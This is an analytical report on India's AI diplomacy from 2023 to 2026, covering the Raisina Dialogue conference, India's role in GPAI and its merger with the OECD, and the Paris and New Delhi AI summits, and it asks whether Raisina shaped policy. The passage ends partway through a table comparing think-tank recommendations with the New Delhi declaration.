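# The Raisina Dialogue in India's AI Diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

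## What is the Raisina Dialogue, and how close is it to the Indian government?

The Raisina Dialogue is a yearly conference on geopolitics and geo-economics in New Delhi. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, and the Ministry of External Affairs (MEA), India's foreign ministry, have hosted it together since they launched it in March 2016. It is named after Raisina Hill, the seat of the central government. Over three days, heads of government, ministers, military commanders, executives and researchers sit on panels about war, trade, climate and technology, including AI.

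At Raisina, ministers give speeches and take questions without committing their countries to anything. No one on the panels negotiates a text for governments to endorse or reject.

India conducted its official AI diplomacy through other channels. One was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body on responsible AI founded in 2020. One country serves as its lead chair each year. Japan held the role in 2023 and India in 2024, when GPAI combined with the AI work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich market economies. India also took part in a series of government-hosted AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The summits initially focused on AI safety but, according to Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026), have become a place for governments to strike deals with large AI companies.

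The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for India's AI policy. It handled India's work in GPAI and organized the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. ORF's partner at Raisina is the foreign ministry rather than MeitY.

"Global South" is a loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It has no membership list, and no country has a mandate to represent it, but Indian leaders often speak on its behalf. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a summit of developing countries in 2023 that "your voice is India's voice". Samir Saran, president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), quoted the line with approval in the foundation's *Conference Booklet* (2023).

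### Growth and formats

The Raisina Dialogue began as "a hundred people in a room", according to *Raisina Chronicles* (Jaishankar and Saran, 2024), a volume of essays and speeches for the conference's tenth year. S. Jaishankar is India's external affairs minister. The 2017 edition drew about 800 participants. The Ministry of External Affairs (2024) put attendance at the 2024 edition at more than 2,500 people from about 115 countries. Observers have compared the conference with the Munich Security Conference and Singapore's Shangri-La Dialogue, and see it as an Indian attempt to rival them.

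The official count for the eleventh edition, held on 5–7 March 2026, was about 2,700 participants from 110 countries. It comes from the High Commission of India, Colombo's *Raisina Dialogue 2026* (2026), a press release from opening day, so it must describe expected attendance. Later accounts give higher figures. After the event, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose director spoke at several sessions, reported over 3,000 people from 120 countries (SIPRI, 2026), while Acton's *Raisina Dialogue 2026 Opens in New Delhi* (2026) gives more than 130 countries. Saran had claimed "nearly 4,000 stakeholders" for the New Delhi conference a year earlier. Either the conference shrank in 2026, when the conflict in Iran disrupted flights, or the organizers count differently from one document to the next. The event is large by any of these counts, but they are too imprecise to support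 a claim about growth since 2024.

The programme in the Observer Research Foundation's *Conference Booklet* (2025) shows how a day at Raisina works. The first day opened with "curtain raisers", panels and roundtables of 50 to 75 minutes. The inaugural session followed at six in the evening. A foreign leader customarily gives the keynote at this session, as President Alexander Stubb of Finland did in 2026. Guests then moved to several simultaneous invitation-only dinners, each on its own subject. At one, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, welcomed the guests, Nandan Nilekani of the software company Infosys spoke about India's record in technology, and a panel followed that included Britain's national security adviser. At another, the head of the MEA's cyber diplomacy division shared a panel with a Microsoft executive. The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, was the only speaker at his dinner,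 in conversation with a moderator. At some editions, the programme has continued past ten at night with "Conversations over Kahwa", named after a spiced tea.

ORF livestreams the public sessions and opens them to journalists. It asks reporters to name both hosts in full in all their coverage, including anything based on offstage conversations.

The organizers have also taken the name abroad. ORF launched a meeting in Sydney in February 2023 and mentioned versions in Berlin and Washington at the time. In 2025 Saran listed forums in the United States, Australia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and said a Mediterranean one was about to start in Marseille. In 2026 he announced Raisina Americas, in Canada. ORF also runs programs alongside the main event: a fellowship for young professionals, a contest for students and, since October 2022, a forum for early-career diplomats.

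### Who runs it

ORF does most of the organizing. Its president, Saran, also curates the conference. Of the seven people ORF named in 2025 as the management and curatorial teams, six were ORF staff and one was a director in the MEA's policy planning division. The formal hosts were more evenly split, with the foreign secretary and a senior policy planning official from the ministry and two senior figures from ORF. Neither list included anyone from MeitY.

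It is still unclear how far the government shapes the agenda. The clearest evidence is from 2023, when India presided over the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Saran wrote in that year's booklet that the G20's ambitions had shaped the agenda and that Raisina "aims to be in step with India's G20 goals". He did not say that the ministry had asked for this, and it may not have needed to. In the same booklet, Misri's predecessor, Vinay Kwatra, congratulated ORF for realizing "the vision of making New Delhi an epicenter of debate".

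Many Indian ministers attend. The Observer Research Foundation's *Raisina Dialogue* (2025) page lists the ministers of finance and commerce among that year's speakers, along with Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY. Jaishankar and Saran write that Modi has attended every inaugural session since 2017 but has addressed the conference only twice, once in person and once online. They present this as a lesson in listening. His attendance is also a strong sign of official favour, since few private conferences can count on having a prime minister in the audience.

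Misri described the ministry's view of the forum's purpose in his message to the 2025 delegates. He said the Raisina meetings had "propelled new thinking", nurtured collaboration between continents and kept up dialogue "while working through differences". He added that the smaller meetings abroad allow for regional partnerships and action. He tied this to a decline of trust in global institutions, which he said "we must salvage and rebuild together". These aims are modest, and Misri did not credit the conference with any decision or agreement or mention AI.

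### Who pays

ORF owes its start to Reliance Industries, the Ambani family's conglomerate and India's richest company. According to *Parent Entity* (2020), in the Indian magazine The Caravan, Reliance's founder, Dhirubhai Ambani, oversaw the think tank's creation in the early 1990s, and the company has been by far its largest donor over the years. ORF's published accounts support this. The table combines two of them, the Observer Research Foundation's *Domestic contributions received* and *Foreign contributions received*, for April 2024 to March 2025, which includes the 2025 conference.

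| Donor to ORF, April 2024 to March 2025 | Million rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | 225.0 | 41% |
| Aramco Asia India (Saudi state oil company) | 85.1 | 15% |
| Gates Foundation | 42.0 | 8% |
| US Department of State | 22.3 | 4% |
| Facebook India, Google and Microsoft together | 16.7 | 3% |
| Ministry of External Affairs | 15.5 | 3% |
| All others | 147.8 | 27% |
| Total | 554.4 | |

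Reliance's share was roughly $2.7 million, given as core funding and general grants, which ORF can spend as it likes. Nearly all the other domestic donors funded particular projects. ORF depended even more on Reliance in some periods, such as the first quarter of 2022, when the company was its only domestic donor.

These sums went to ORF as a whole, and the accounts do not show which of them paid for Raisina. A donor to ORF is therefore not necessarily a sponsor of the conference, a distinction that matters most for the technology companies. Apple, Qualcomm and Google also gave ORF money in other recent years. Carnegie India, another think tank in New Delhi, is more explicit about the partners in its own yearly event, the Global Technology Summit, which it also hosts jointly with the MEA. Its *GTS 2025 Report* (2025) lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them. Some of ORF's donors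 do fund work on AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page records a $50,000 grant in 2026 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities.

The government's own payments for Raisina have been small. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Financial Assistance to the Universities/ Institutions for conducting research, seminars, conferences* lists a grant for Raisina that rose from 8 million rupees in 2016–17 to 10 million (about $140,000) in 2019–20. The ministry gave almost the same amount each year to the Indian Ocean Conference, which a different think tank runs, and 6 million rupees to the Global Technology Summit in 2019–20. Raisina was therefore one of several conferences the ministry supported, and its funding did not set it apart. ORF's total receipts from the ministry, for all projects, reached 52 million rupees in the year to March 2024 and then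 fell.

### Why a government wants such a forum

Jaishankar was foreign minister when he and Saran, the head of the think tank, explained the motive for Raisina in a book that the think tank published. They argue that the old custodians of the international order have lost both credibility and the power to bring everyone together, which is why India "felt it necessary to invest in a global arena for ideation and deliberation". They describe Raisina as the place where the world comes to understand India and where India "shapes the world".

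Raisina lets Indian ministers address foreign counterparts without travelling abroad. It also puts them beside people who have no seat at intergovernmental meetings. In 2025 Jaishankar shared a panel on politics and business with Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, and the heads of an Italian shipbuilder and the European arm of the Swift payments network. The Singju Post published a transcript.

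A minister can also try out an argument there at little risk, because no text records a phrase that falls flat as India's position. Others repeat the phrases that catch on. Acton, who was in the hall in 2026, described Stubb quoting Jaishankar's old complaint that Europe treats its own problems as the world's but not the world's problems as its own. The audience applauded at length. This was useful to India's foreign ministry because a European president was choosing to repeat India's criticism of Europe in Delhi. Stubb also said in the speech that India should have a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, though his saying so did not bring India any closer to one.

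Evidence that the conference influences Indian policy is harder to find. According to GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, prime ministers have largely controlled India's foreign policy since Jawaharlal Nehru's day, with the MEA carrying it out, and foreign-policy think tanks have had little money and poor access to information. ORF is clearly better funded, and its access is better than most. Even so, when the prime minister makes policy, a conference is more useful for presenting decisions than for reaching them.

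### A showcase or an open debate?

The Caravan went further, describing the partnership as an exchange in which ORF advertises itself on a grand stage and the government gets to "polish up its image before the global elite", while a company with every reason to seek the government's favour pays for it. It called ORF "increasingly an overt agent in Indian diplomacy". It also pointed to a family tie. Jaishankar became minister in May 2019, and his son Dhruva joined ORF that September to lead its new American venture. Dhruva had worked for a different think tank while his father was foreign secretary, and had cited a "firewall" between his professional and personal lives. He was still at ORF's American arm in 2025, as its executive director, and recorded interviews at that year's Raisina. ORF America's *Presentation* (2025) page lists one with Peru's foreign minister.

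The organizers say Raisina exists for disagreement. Jaishankar and Saran call it a forum that "engages freely in debate, discussion, and disputation" and is open to voices that older conferences leave out. They describe its discussions as "frank and usually honest". Saran closed by urging the 2025 delegates to "debate, disagree and discover".

The Raisina Dialogue has given a platform to opposing sides in quarrels between other countries. In 2023 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, defended his government's line on Ukraine there, and the programme also listed the foreign ministers of Britain and France. There is less evidence that the conference is open to disagreement with the Indian government. One panel that year discussed the term "electoral autocracy", which some political scientists had by then applied to India. In its text for the session, ORF called the term "feckless" and asked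 whether "liberal elite criticism of supposed institutional decay" was itself undemocratic. The five speakers included a member of Modi's economic advisory council and the political director of Viktor Orbán's office in Hungary. Indian opposition politicians have had some part in the conference. Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of parliament, was on the jury of the student contest in 2025, but the ministers had the main stage.

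## What did India do in GPAI and at the AI summits?

India was a founding member of GPAI in June 2020. It won the election for council chair in November 2022 with more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes, according to *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a government web page from Digital India. The winner held three posts in three years, so India was incoming chair under Japan in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025. Many accounts wrongly conclude from the election that India chaired the body in 2023. *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, announced that Japan would serve a one-year term as chair starting in November 2022.

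The Indian government added to the confusion. Its statement, quoted in Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022), described a "symbolic takeover from France" at a meeting in Tokyo, but also listed Japan as lead chair and India as incoming chair. India then hosted GPAI's annual summit in December 2023, which seemed like the chair's job. Japan had also hosted the 2022 summit just as its year as chair began.

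### The December 2023 declaration

The New Delhi summit ran from 12 to 14 December 2023 and brought together GPAI's 29 members, including the European Union, according to Anand's *Global Partnership on AI*. On the second day, ministers approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). They reaffirmed the OECD's principles on AI, which they described as "rooted in democratic values and human rights", and promised to keep working at home towards safe and trustworthy AI through regulations, policies or standards "as appropriate". That wording left each government to decide how much to do.

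India's themes are prominent in the declaration. The ministers acknowledged a need for "equitable access to resources". They supported "the intention of India", as the next lead chair, to promote projects that would widen access to computing power, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds, provided the projects complied with intellectual property and data protection law. They also backed the development of skills, infrastructure and risk management in low- and middle-income countries, said they would look for new members there, and made sustainable agriculture a GPAI theme. The declaration sets no budget or deadline for any of this.

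### The merger with the OECD

India took over GPAI while the future of its secretariat was unsettled. The OECD had hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. The members failed to negotiate a replacement and extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) found that GPAI had also struggled to settle on a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission.

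GPAI's (2024) concept note for the merger records how the members decided on it. A working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May. It offered the choice of moving the secretariat out of the OECD and changing nothing else, or combining GPAI with the OECD's work on AI and keeping the GPAI name. In March the executive council chose to combine. Ministers had until 28 June to object to the final version, so the main decision was in place before they met in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The declaration they issued there announced the merger (GPAI, 2024).

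India had wanted more from the deal than a home for the secretariat. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024), drawing on government insiders, reported that India aimed to make GPAI the leading authority on AI, including its regulation. India also hoped to expand GPAI to 65 member countries by the following February and to bring in more of the Global South, because European countries dominated the body.

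The merged partnership started with 44 countries, according to OECD (2024). They take part on an "equal footing", which matters to India because it is not an OECD member. In the GPAI note, this means no distinctions between members in discussions, decisions, the work programme or the admission of new members. Members decide by consensus. Those outside the OECD would pay €20,000 a year, down from the €54,000 members had been paying for the old secretariat.

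The equality has limits. The secretariat remains at the OECD and follows OECD rules of procedure. Members approve the partnership's budget, but India has no say in adopting the overall OECD budget that includes it. New members must adhere to the OECD's AI principles. India benefited by gaining an equal say in the OECD's AI work at a reduced price. But only seven months earlier, also in New Delhi, the ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". In December 2024 they confirmed in their Belgrade declaration (GPAI, 2024) that the body was still called GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

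The expansion fell well short of India's hopes. The merger added only countries that were already in the OECD. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 countries and the EU, and Senegal is the only African member. The two latest additions are Malta and Saudi Arabia.

India's IT ministry, MeitY, gave a more flattering account in its report on the July summit, which GPAI published. The ministry said Global South countries "acknowledged and appreciated" India's role in giving them a voice. But it was describing its own event, which it also used to showcase India's $1.25 billion national AI programme. About 2,000 people attended in person.

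India co-chaired the merged body's plenary with Slovakia for the rest of 2024. Its ministry hosted the partnership's ministers again on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit, but by then Singapore and South Korea were the chairs (GPAI, 2026).

### Paris, February 2025

The AI summit series is separate from GPAI and has no permanent secretariat or membership. India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, India did not join the small group of governments that issued the leaders' declaration, but it was part of a larger group that endorsed the ministers' statement a day later.

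France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. India's role consisted mainly of Modi presiding over the leaders' session with President Emmanuel Macron and giving an opening address. He called for open-source systems and for datasets free of bias. He argued that governance also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. He played down fears of mass unemployment, saying that technology had always changed the nature of work without abolishing it. At the close he offered to host the next summit, which brought the series to New Delhi.

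The summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI covered sustainability, human rights, digital divides and the concentration of the AI market. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed it, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse it. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The American position has to be inferred from a speech by Vice President JD Vance, who wanted more talk of opportunity and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation.

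The two governments objected for different reasons, and no small change of wording would obviously have satisfied both. As co-chair in Paris, India had a prominent role but no means of getting them to sign. It secured both signatures a year later, when it hosted the summit.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India arranged the AI Impact Summit around three "sutras", or guiding principles: People, Planet and Progress. Under these were seven working groups, called "chakras", which officials had prepared well in advance. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government backgrounder published the week before the summit, reported that more than 100 countries were engaged in the groups. Each group had a section in the final declaration, with one or more products attached.

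| Working group | Product in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |
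| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI |

None of it is binding. In the official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the governments mostly "take note" of these products, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without adopting it. They go slightly further on the principles on efficient AI, which they recognize "would guide us". Almost every product is labeled "voluntary", and the playbooks are reference works.

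The declaration's wording was settled by 10 February, when a working party of EU governments received a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final text differs from that draft only in small corrections of language. The declaration was expected on Friday 20 February but came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Since the wording had hardly changed, the delay probably had more to do with collecting endorsements.

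This also helps explain why sources disagree about when the summit ended. The declaration is dated 19 February, the day of the leaders' meeting. The state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) reported on 21 February that the summit had closed the day before, which matches the official schedule of 16–20 February. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026) gives the end date as the 21st, when the government released the declaration. The 20th is the better end date for the summit proper.

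The attendance figures are harder to reconcile. Singh and colleagues give about 600,000 people, delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. Rai, a former auditor general of India who wrote favourably of the event, gives about 300,000 people and over 80 countries. Neither explains how attendees were counted. By either count, the event was far larger than a normal diplomatic summit because it included a public exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors.

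The number of endorsements rose after the summit. On 21 February there were 88, which the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke down as 86 countries and two organizations in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some accounts, including one of the Carnegie India essays, count the two organizations twice by giving the total as 92 countries plus the organizations.

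The list of endorsers includes the United States, China, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Getting all of them to endorse one text was a success for Indian diplomacy, but it also indicates how little the text requires of anyone. It does not mention human rights or democratic values, which GPAI's ministers had affirmed in the same city in 2023, though it does include the phrase "respecting national sovereignty".

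Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, separately signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. These commitments are also voluntary, but more specific than anything the governments endorsed. The summit also brought announcements of more than $200 billion in AI investment. Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments" and found mixed feelings among people who had hoped for a real shift in how the world governs AI.

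### From safety to impact

The Bletchley Park summit focused on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. Governments and companies agreed that states should test new models before release, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Carnegie India essays trace what happened next by counting references to AI safety in each summit's declaration.

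| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

(The essays give nine countries for Seoul but name ten. The New Delhi figure follows the foreign ministry's list.)

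The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Rai says it contains a shared commitment to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but the word "safe" does not appear either. The working group was called Safe and Trusted AI, but its section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". According to Singh and colleagues, the group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which seems to have become the Trusted AI Commons. By then, the British and American governments preferred the word "security". Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute just after the Paris summit, and the United States had dropped "safety" from its institute's name a few months later.

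Other parts of the summit programme still addressed safety. IndiaAI's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Background Note* argues that poorer countries lack the tools to test models before deployment or audit them afterwards, so effective oversight could become available only to rich countries. One session, described in Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), was about how developing economies could shape safety standards together. In PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Modi asked for a "glass box" approach, with safety rules that outsiders can see and verify. He also cited the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources in pursuit of a single goal. None of this was included in the declaration, whose wording was already fixed.

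The complaint about the series' direction predates the New Delhi summit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" afterward and wanted the next one to put the security risks of advanced AI near the top of its agenda. The case for his view has become stronger as models have improved. The early summits gave governments a reason to build testing bodies and gave companies commitments they could be held to. The New Delhi commitments on usage data and languages are useful, but they would not help anyone find out whether a new model is dangerous.

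Those who welcome the change think the early agenda was too narrow. Singh and colleagues say the summits had neglected who controls the resources AI depends on and whether the technology reaches the people who could most use it. They argue that rules written around the leading developers could entrench the existing concentration of power. Carnegie India is a partner of India's foreign ministry, so it is not a detached observer. Still, the point is fair, because most governments will never regulate a company that builds frontier models but must still decide how to use AI in clinics and schools.

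*Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in the Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser, defends the move from harms to benefits on more tactical grounds, arguing that it made the subject broad enough for countries with opposed views on regulation to agree. This is probably right about 2026, given the American attitude in Paris. But safety does not always divide the major powers, since the United States, China and India had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which was mostly about risk.

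## What has been said about AI at Raisina, and did it shape policy?

AI was a small part of the Raisina Dialogue of March 2025, which opened five weeks after the Paris summit. The programme from the Observer Research Foundation (2025) lists 71 sessions over three days. That count includes every panel, speech, working meal and private meeting, but excludes breaks, music, a series of short interviews and side events. Five sessions (7%) have AI in the title, and three more mention it in their descriptions or questions, for a total of 11%.

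Five sessions were on AI and four had "climate" in their titles, so AI was fairly well represented for a specialist subject. But only one of the AI sessions took place in the main hall, compared with three of the climate sessions. The other four AI sessions were by invitation only: a lunch panel about China, two meetings with a group of research fellows, and a breakfast for an India–US task force.

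### The 2025 conference

The session in the main hall had the title "Winning the AI Marathon: India in the Global AI Race". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, shared the stage for 40 minutes with Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, and Vinod Dham, a venture capitalist. The programme gives six sets of questions for them:

- Can India match richer countries' spending on computing power, and can it get the most advanced chips?
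- How can developers build good language models for a country with so many languages?
- Has DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap and capable models, shown that China can catch up with the United States?
- Where will India find enough AI engineers?
- What advantages do a large workforce and a habit of working cheaply bring?
- Will the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates inevitably work together?

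None of these deals with AI safety or international AI rules, although India had just offered to host the next AI summit. In Paris, Modi had stressed access for everyone, but the subject in Delhi was how India could win a race. The two aims are compatible, since a country with its own models and computing power has more to share, but they call for different policies. The programme shows only what the organizers wanted the speakers to discuss, and Vaishnaw may have steered the conversation elsewhere.

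The lunch on China, "Authoritarian AI: Understanding the Politburo of Innovation", also started from DeepSeek. One question was whether governments could improve US export controls "to maintain the West's tech edge", an odd concern for a conference that prides itself on voices from outside the West. Another, closer to India's usual themes, was whether countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America would gain or lose bargaining power as they chose between rival AI systems. The panel included Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's technology envoy, and an executive from G42, an Emirati AI company.

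Elsewhere in the programme, AI came up mainly as a matter of national strength. India's deputy national security adviser chaired a private breakfast on innovation, with a keynote by the head of the air force. The organizers asked how other countries could be "at the table and not on the menu" if the United States and China dominated AI. A panel of military chiefs from India, the United States, Japan, Australia and the Philippines included AI in its list of new defence technologies.

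The research fellows, the first group in a US–India fellowship run by ORF's American arm, had the closest contact with the officials who make India's AI policy. According to ORF America's *U.S.-India AI Fellows at the 2025 Raisina Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025), they met Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official and the head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, behind closed doors. They also met Arvind Gupta, co-founder of the Digital India Foundation. The purpose was "to learn about current developments" in Indian policy. The fellows discussed early findings from their own research in separate breakout sessions. In this account, information passed from the government to the fellows.

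More MeitY officials took part on the day after the three-day conference, when the foreign ministry and ORF held a half-day event on digital public infrastructure (DPI). These are shared digital systems for identity, payments and data, such as India's Aadhaar identity scheme and UPI payment system. One panel discussed how data from these systems could be used for AI, and how to reconcile that with privacy. A MeitY joint secretary was on the panel, and S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, gave the keynote that followed. ORF America reports that Gill spoke about using DPI to speed up AI adoption in developing economies. Although this was a side event, it was much closer to the substance of India's AI diplomacy than the discussion of an AI race in the main hall.

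### A rehearsal for the summit, October 2025

The next AI sessions under the Raisina name took place in October 2025, four months before the AI Impact Summit. They were part of the Raisina Forum for the Future of Diplomacy, the meeting for early-career diplomats that ORF held in partnership with the foreign ministry. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an ORF report (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026), lists the main points of each session.

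"The AI Imperative: Dial LLM for Growth", on 4 October, covered India's leadership in AI governance, human capital, the "democratization of AI resources" and safe and trusted AI. The last three match the names of working groups at the coming summit almost word for word. The session also covered AI diplomacy "through summits, showcases and multistakeholder engagement". It looks like a sensible briefing for young diplomats on India's plans.

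The session on 5 October was less promotional. It covered technologies with both civilian and military uses, including AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Panellists wanted regulation that could adapt as the technology changed, and early-warning mechanisms to catch risks before they spread. India's summit declaration later left out safety concerns of this kind.

### The 2026 conference

AI was more prominent in March 2026, two weeks after the Impact Summit. "Tomorrowland: Towards a Tech-topia" was one of the conference's six themes, alongside others on trade, climate and conflict. At the opening session, Foreign Minister Jaishankar said the discussions would be about new capabilities, "above all technology, particularly artificial intelligence", according to New Kerala's *Jaishankar at Raisina Dialogue* (2026). His other examples were military, economic, energy and human resources, so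 he was again treating AI as a source of national power.

Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who had led the creation of Aadhaar, argued instead that India's strength was in deploying AI on a huge scale for farmers, teachers and small businesses, according to Business Today's summary of his talk, *Nandan Nilekani on AI for Bharat* (2026). That would require tools in 22 Indian languages and in lesser-resourced tribal ones, at prices people could afford in rupees rather than prices set in dollars. Brhat's *Raisina Dialogues 2026* (2026), an admiring report on the conference, adds that he said Indians are well disposed towards AI because they have already seen Aadhaar and UPI make a practical difference to their lives.

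Speakers on the panel "Intelligence Bias: Equity, Inclusion and Growth in the Age of AI" were less confident. The best account is Acton (2026), an opinion piece in *Raisina* by a member of the audience. Smriti Irani, a former Indian minister who had sat on the China panel a year earlier, said AI had democratized the use of technology. Rajesh Gupta, a dean at the University of California San Diego, worried that machines with their own agency might not follow the rules and laws that people do. Meredith Walker, an American economist, said modern economies depend on knowing who pays when something goes wrong, and that with AI "it does need to be a human".

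Tshering Cigay Dorji, who used to run Bhutan's Thimphu TechPark, raised the hardest question for India when he asked how a very small country with no AI infrastructure of its own can benefit from AI instead of being bypassed. Acton's own answer was that, for now, such a country mostly depends on others. Bhutan is developing a model to teach its national language, Dzongkha, but with tools built abroad and under rules that other countries are writing. Nilekani's approach could help Bhutan use AI sooner but would not remove that dependence. The panel reached no conclusion, which Acton thought was reasonable because nobody has one yet.

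### What the dates rule out

Raisina probably did not shape the agreements closest to it in time, because governments had already published each text before the conference met. The 2024 conference came about ten weeks after GPAI's New Delhi summit, the 2025 conference five weeks after the Paris summit, and the 2026 conference two weeks after the Impact Summit.

The dates do not rule out influence on later decisions. The 2024 conference was shortly before GPAI's executive council chose to combine with the OECD's AI work, and the 2025 conference was eleven months before the Impact Summit. Ministers may also have picked up ideas in private conversations that left no record. Good evidence of influence would be a proposal that someone made at Raisina before it was government policy and that later appeared in an official text. The 2025 programme and the accounts of the 2026 sessions contain no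 such proposal.

### The hundred pathways

One idea from 2026, Nilekani's goal of creating 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030, can be traced from the summit to the conference. A pathway is a playbook and a set of reusable tools that together let one organization copy an AI service that already works at another. The playbook covers matters such as whom to involve and how to win users' trust. The tools might include software components, safety guardrails and training materials.

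The standard example is an advice service for farmers. The Indian state of Maharashtra took nine months to build it, Ethiopia then built a comparable one in three months, and the Indian dairy cooperative Amul took three weeks. These figures come from *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026), a note by EkStep Foundation, the nonprofit that Nilekani co-founded. They measure how long it took to launch a service, not whether farmers earned more from it. Amul's network of 3.6 million dairy farmers was also a large advantage, so the playbook may be only part of the reason for its speed.

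Nilekani announced the plan at the Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, in a conversation with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that appears in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). He warned there that people would turn against AI if all it brought them was deepfakes and higher power bills. The next day he presented the plan again and called the coalition behind it "a big tent" that anyone could join, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026). It had eleven founding members:

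- the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya
- the UN Development Programme
- Anthropic and the Google Foundation
- the Gates Foundation, EkStep, Qhala, Carnegie India and ORF

The plan therefore had its members, target and deadline before Raisina opened. Nilekani returned to it at the conference and, in Brhat's paraphrase, said the challenge was now to identify the hundred pathways. The campaign did use a quotation from Raisina. EkStep Foundation's note, published the same month, opens with his remark there that "societal productivity" is the hardest kind of gain to get from AI. But he has made much the same argument elsewhere. The Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026) covers his speech at an economic policy forum. Prokerala's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026) reports that in October he told a Bloomberg conference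 in New Delhi that India would lead in how AI is "diffused and delivered".

ORF may have contributed more than Raisina did. In November 2025 it held a workshop with EkStep in Cape Town on a framework for adopting AI for particular uses. EkStep staff and Carnegie India published what seems to be the same framework in January 2026, and it is now part of the argument for the pathways. In February ORF became a founding member of the coalition. The workshop could plausibly have contributed to this international project without the Raisina conference being involved.

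### ORF's 22 events before the summit

The Cape Town workshop was one of 22 events that ORF held between August 2025 and January 2026 to prepare for the Impact Summit. They took place in cities including Nagpur, Cairo, Barcelona and Menlo Park, California. Only the two October sessions carried the Raisina name. The foreign ministry was a partner in those two, and India's mission in Geneva and its embassy in Paris were partners in one event each. MeitY, the summit's organizer, is not listed as a partner in any of the 22.

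Yadav and colleagues drew seven recommendations from the events and predicted that the discussions would "contribute towards the Leaders' Declaration". The table lists the recommendations alongside the products attached to that declaration.

| ORF recommendation | Closest product in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Govern AI for trust and resilience, without rigid rules | Trusted AI Commons |
| Protect local data and stop its extraction from the Global South | None |
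| Invest in skills and in people who combine AI with other expertise | Reskilling principles and workforce playbook |
| Use India's large population to test and spread uses of AI | Global AI Impact Commons |
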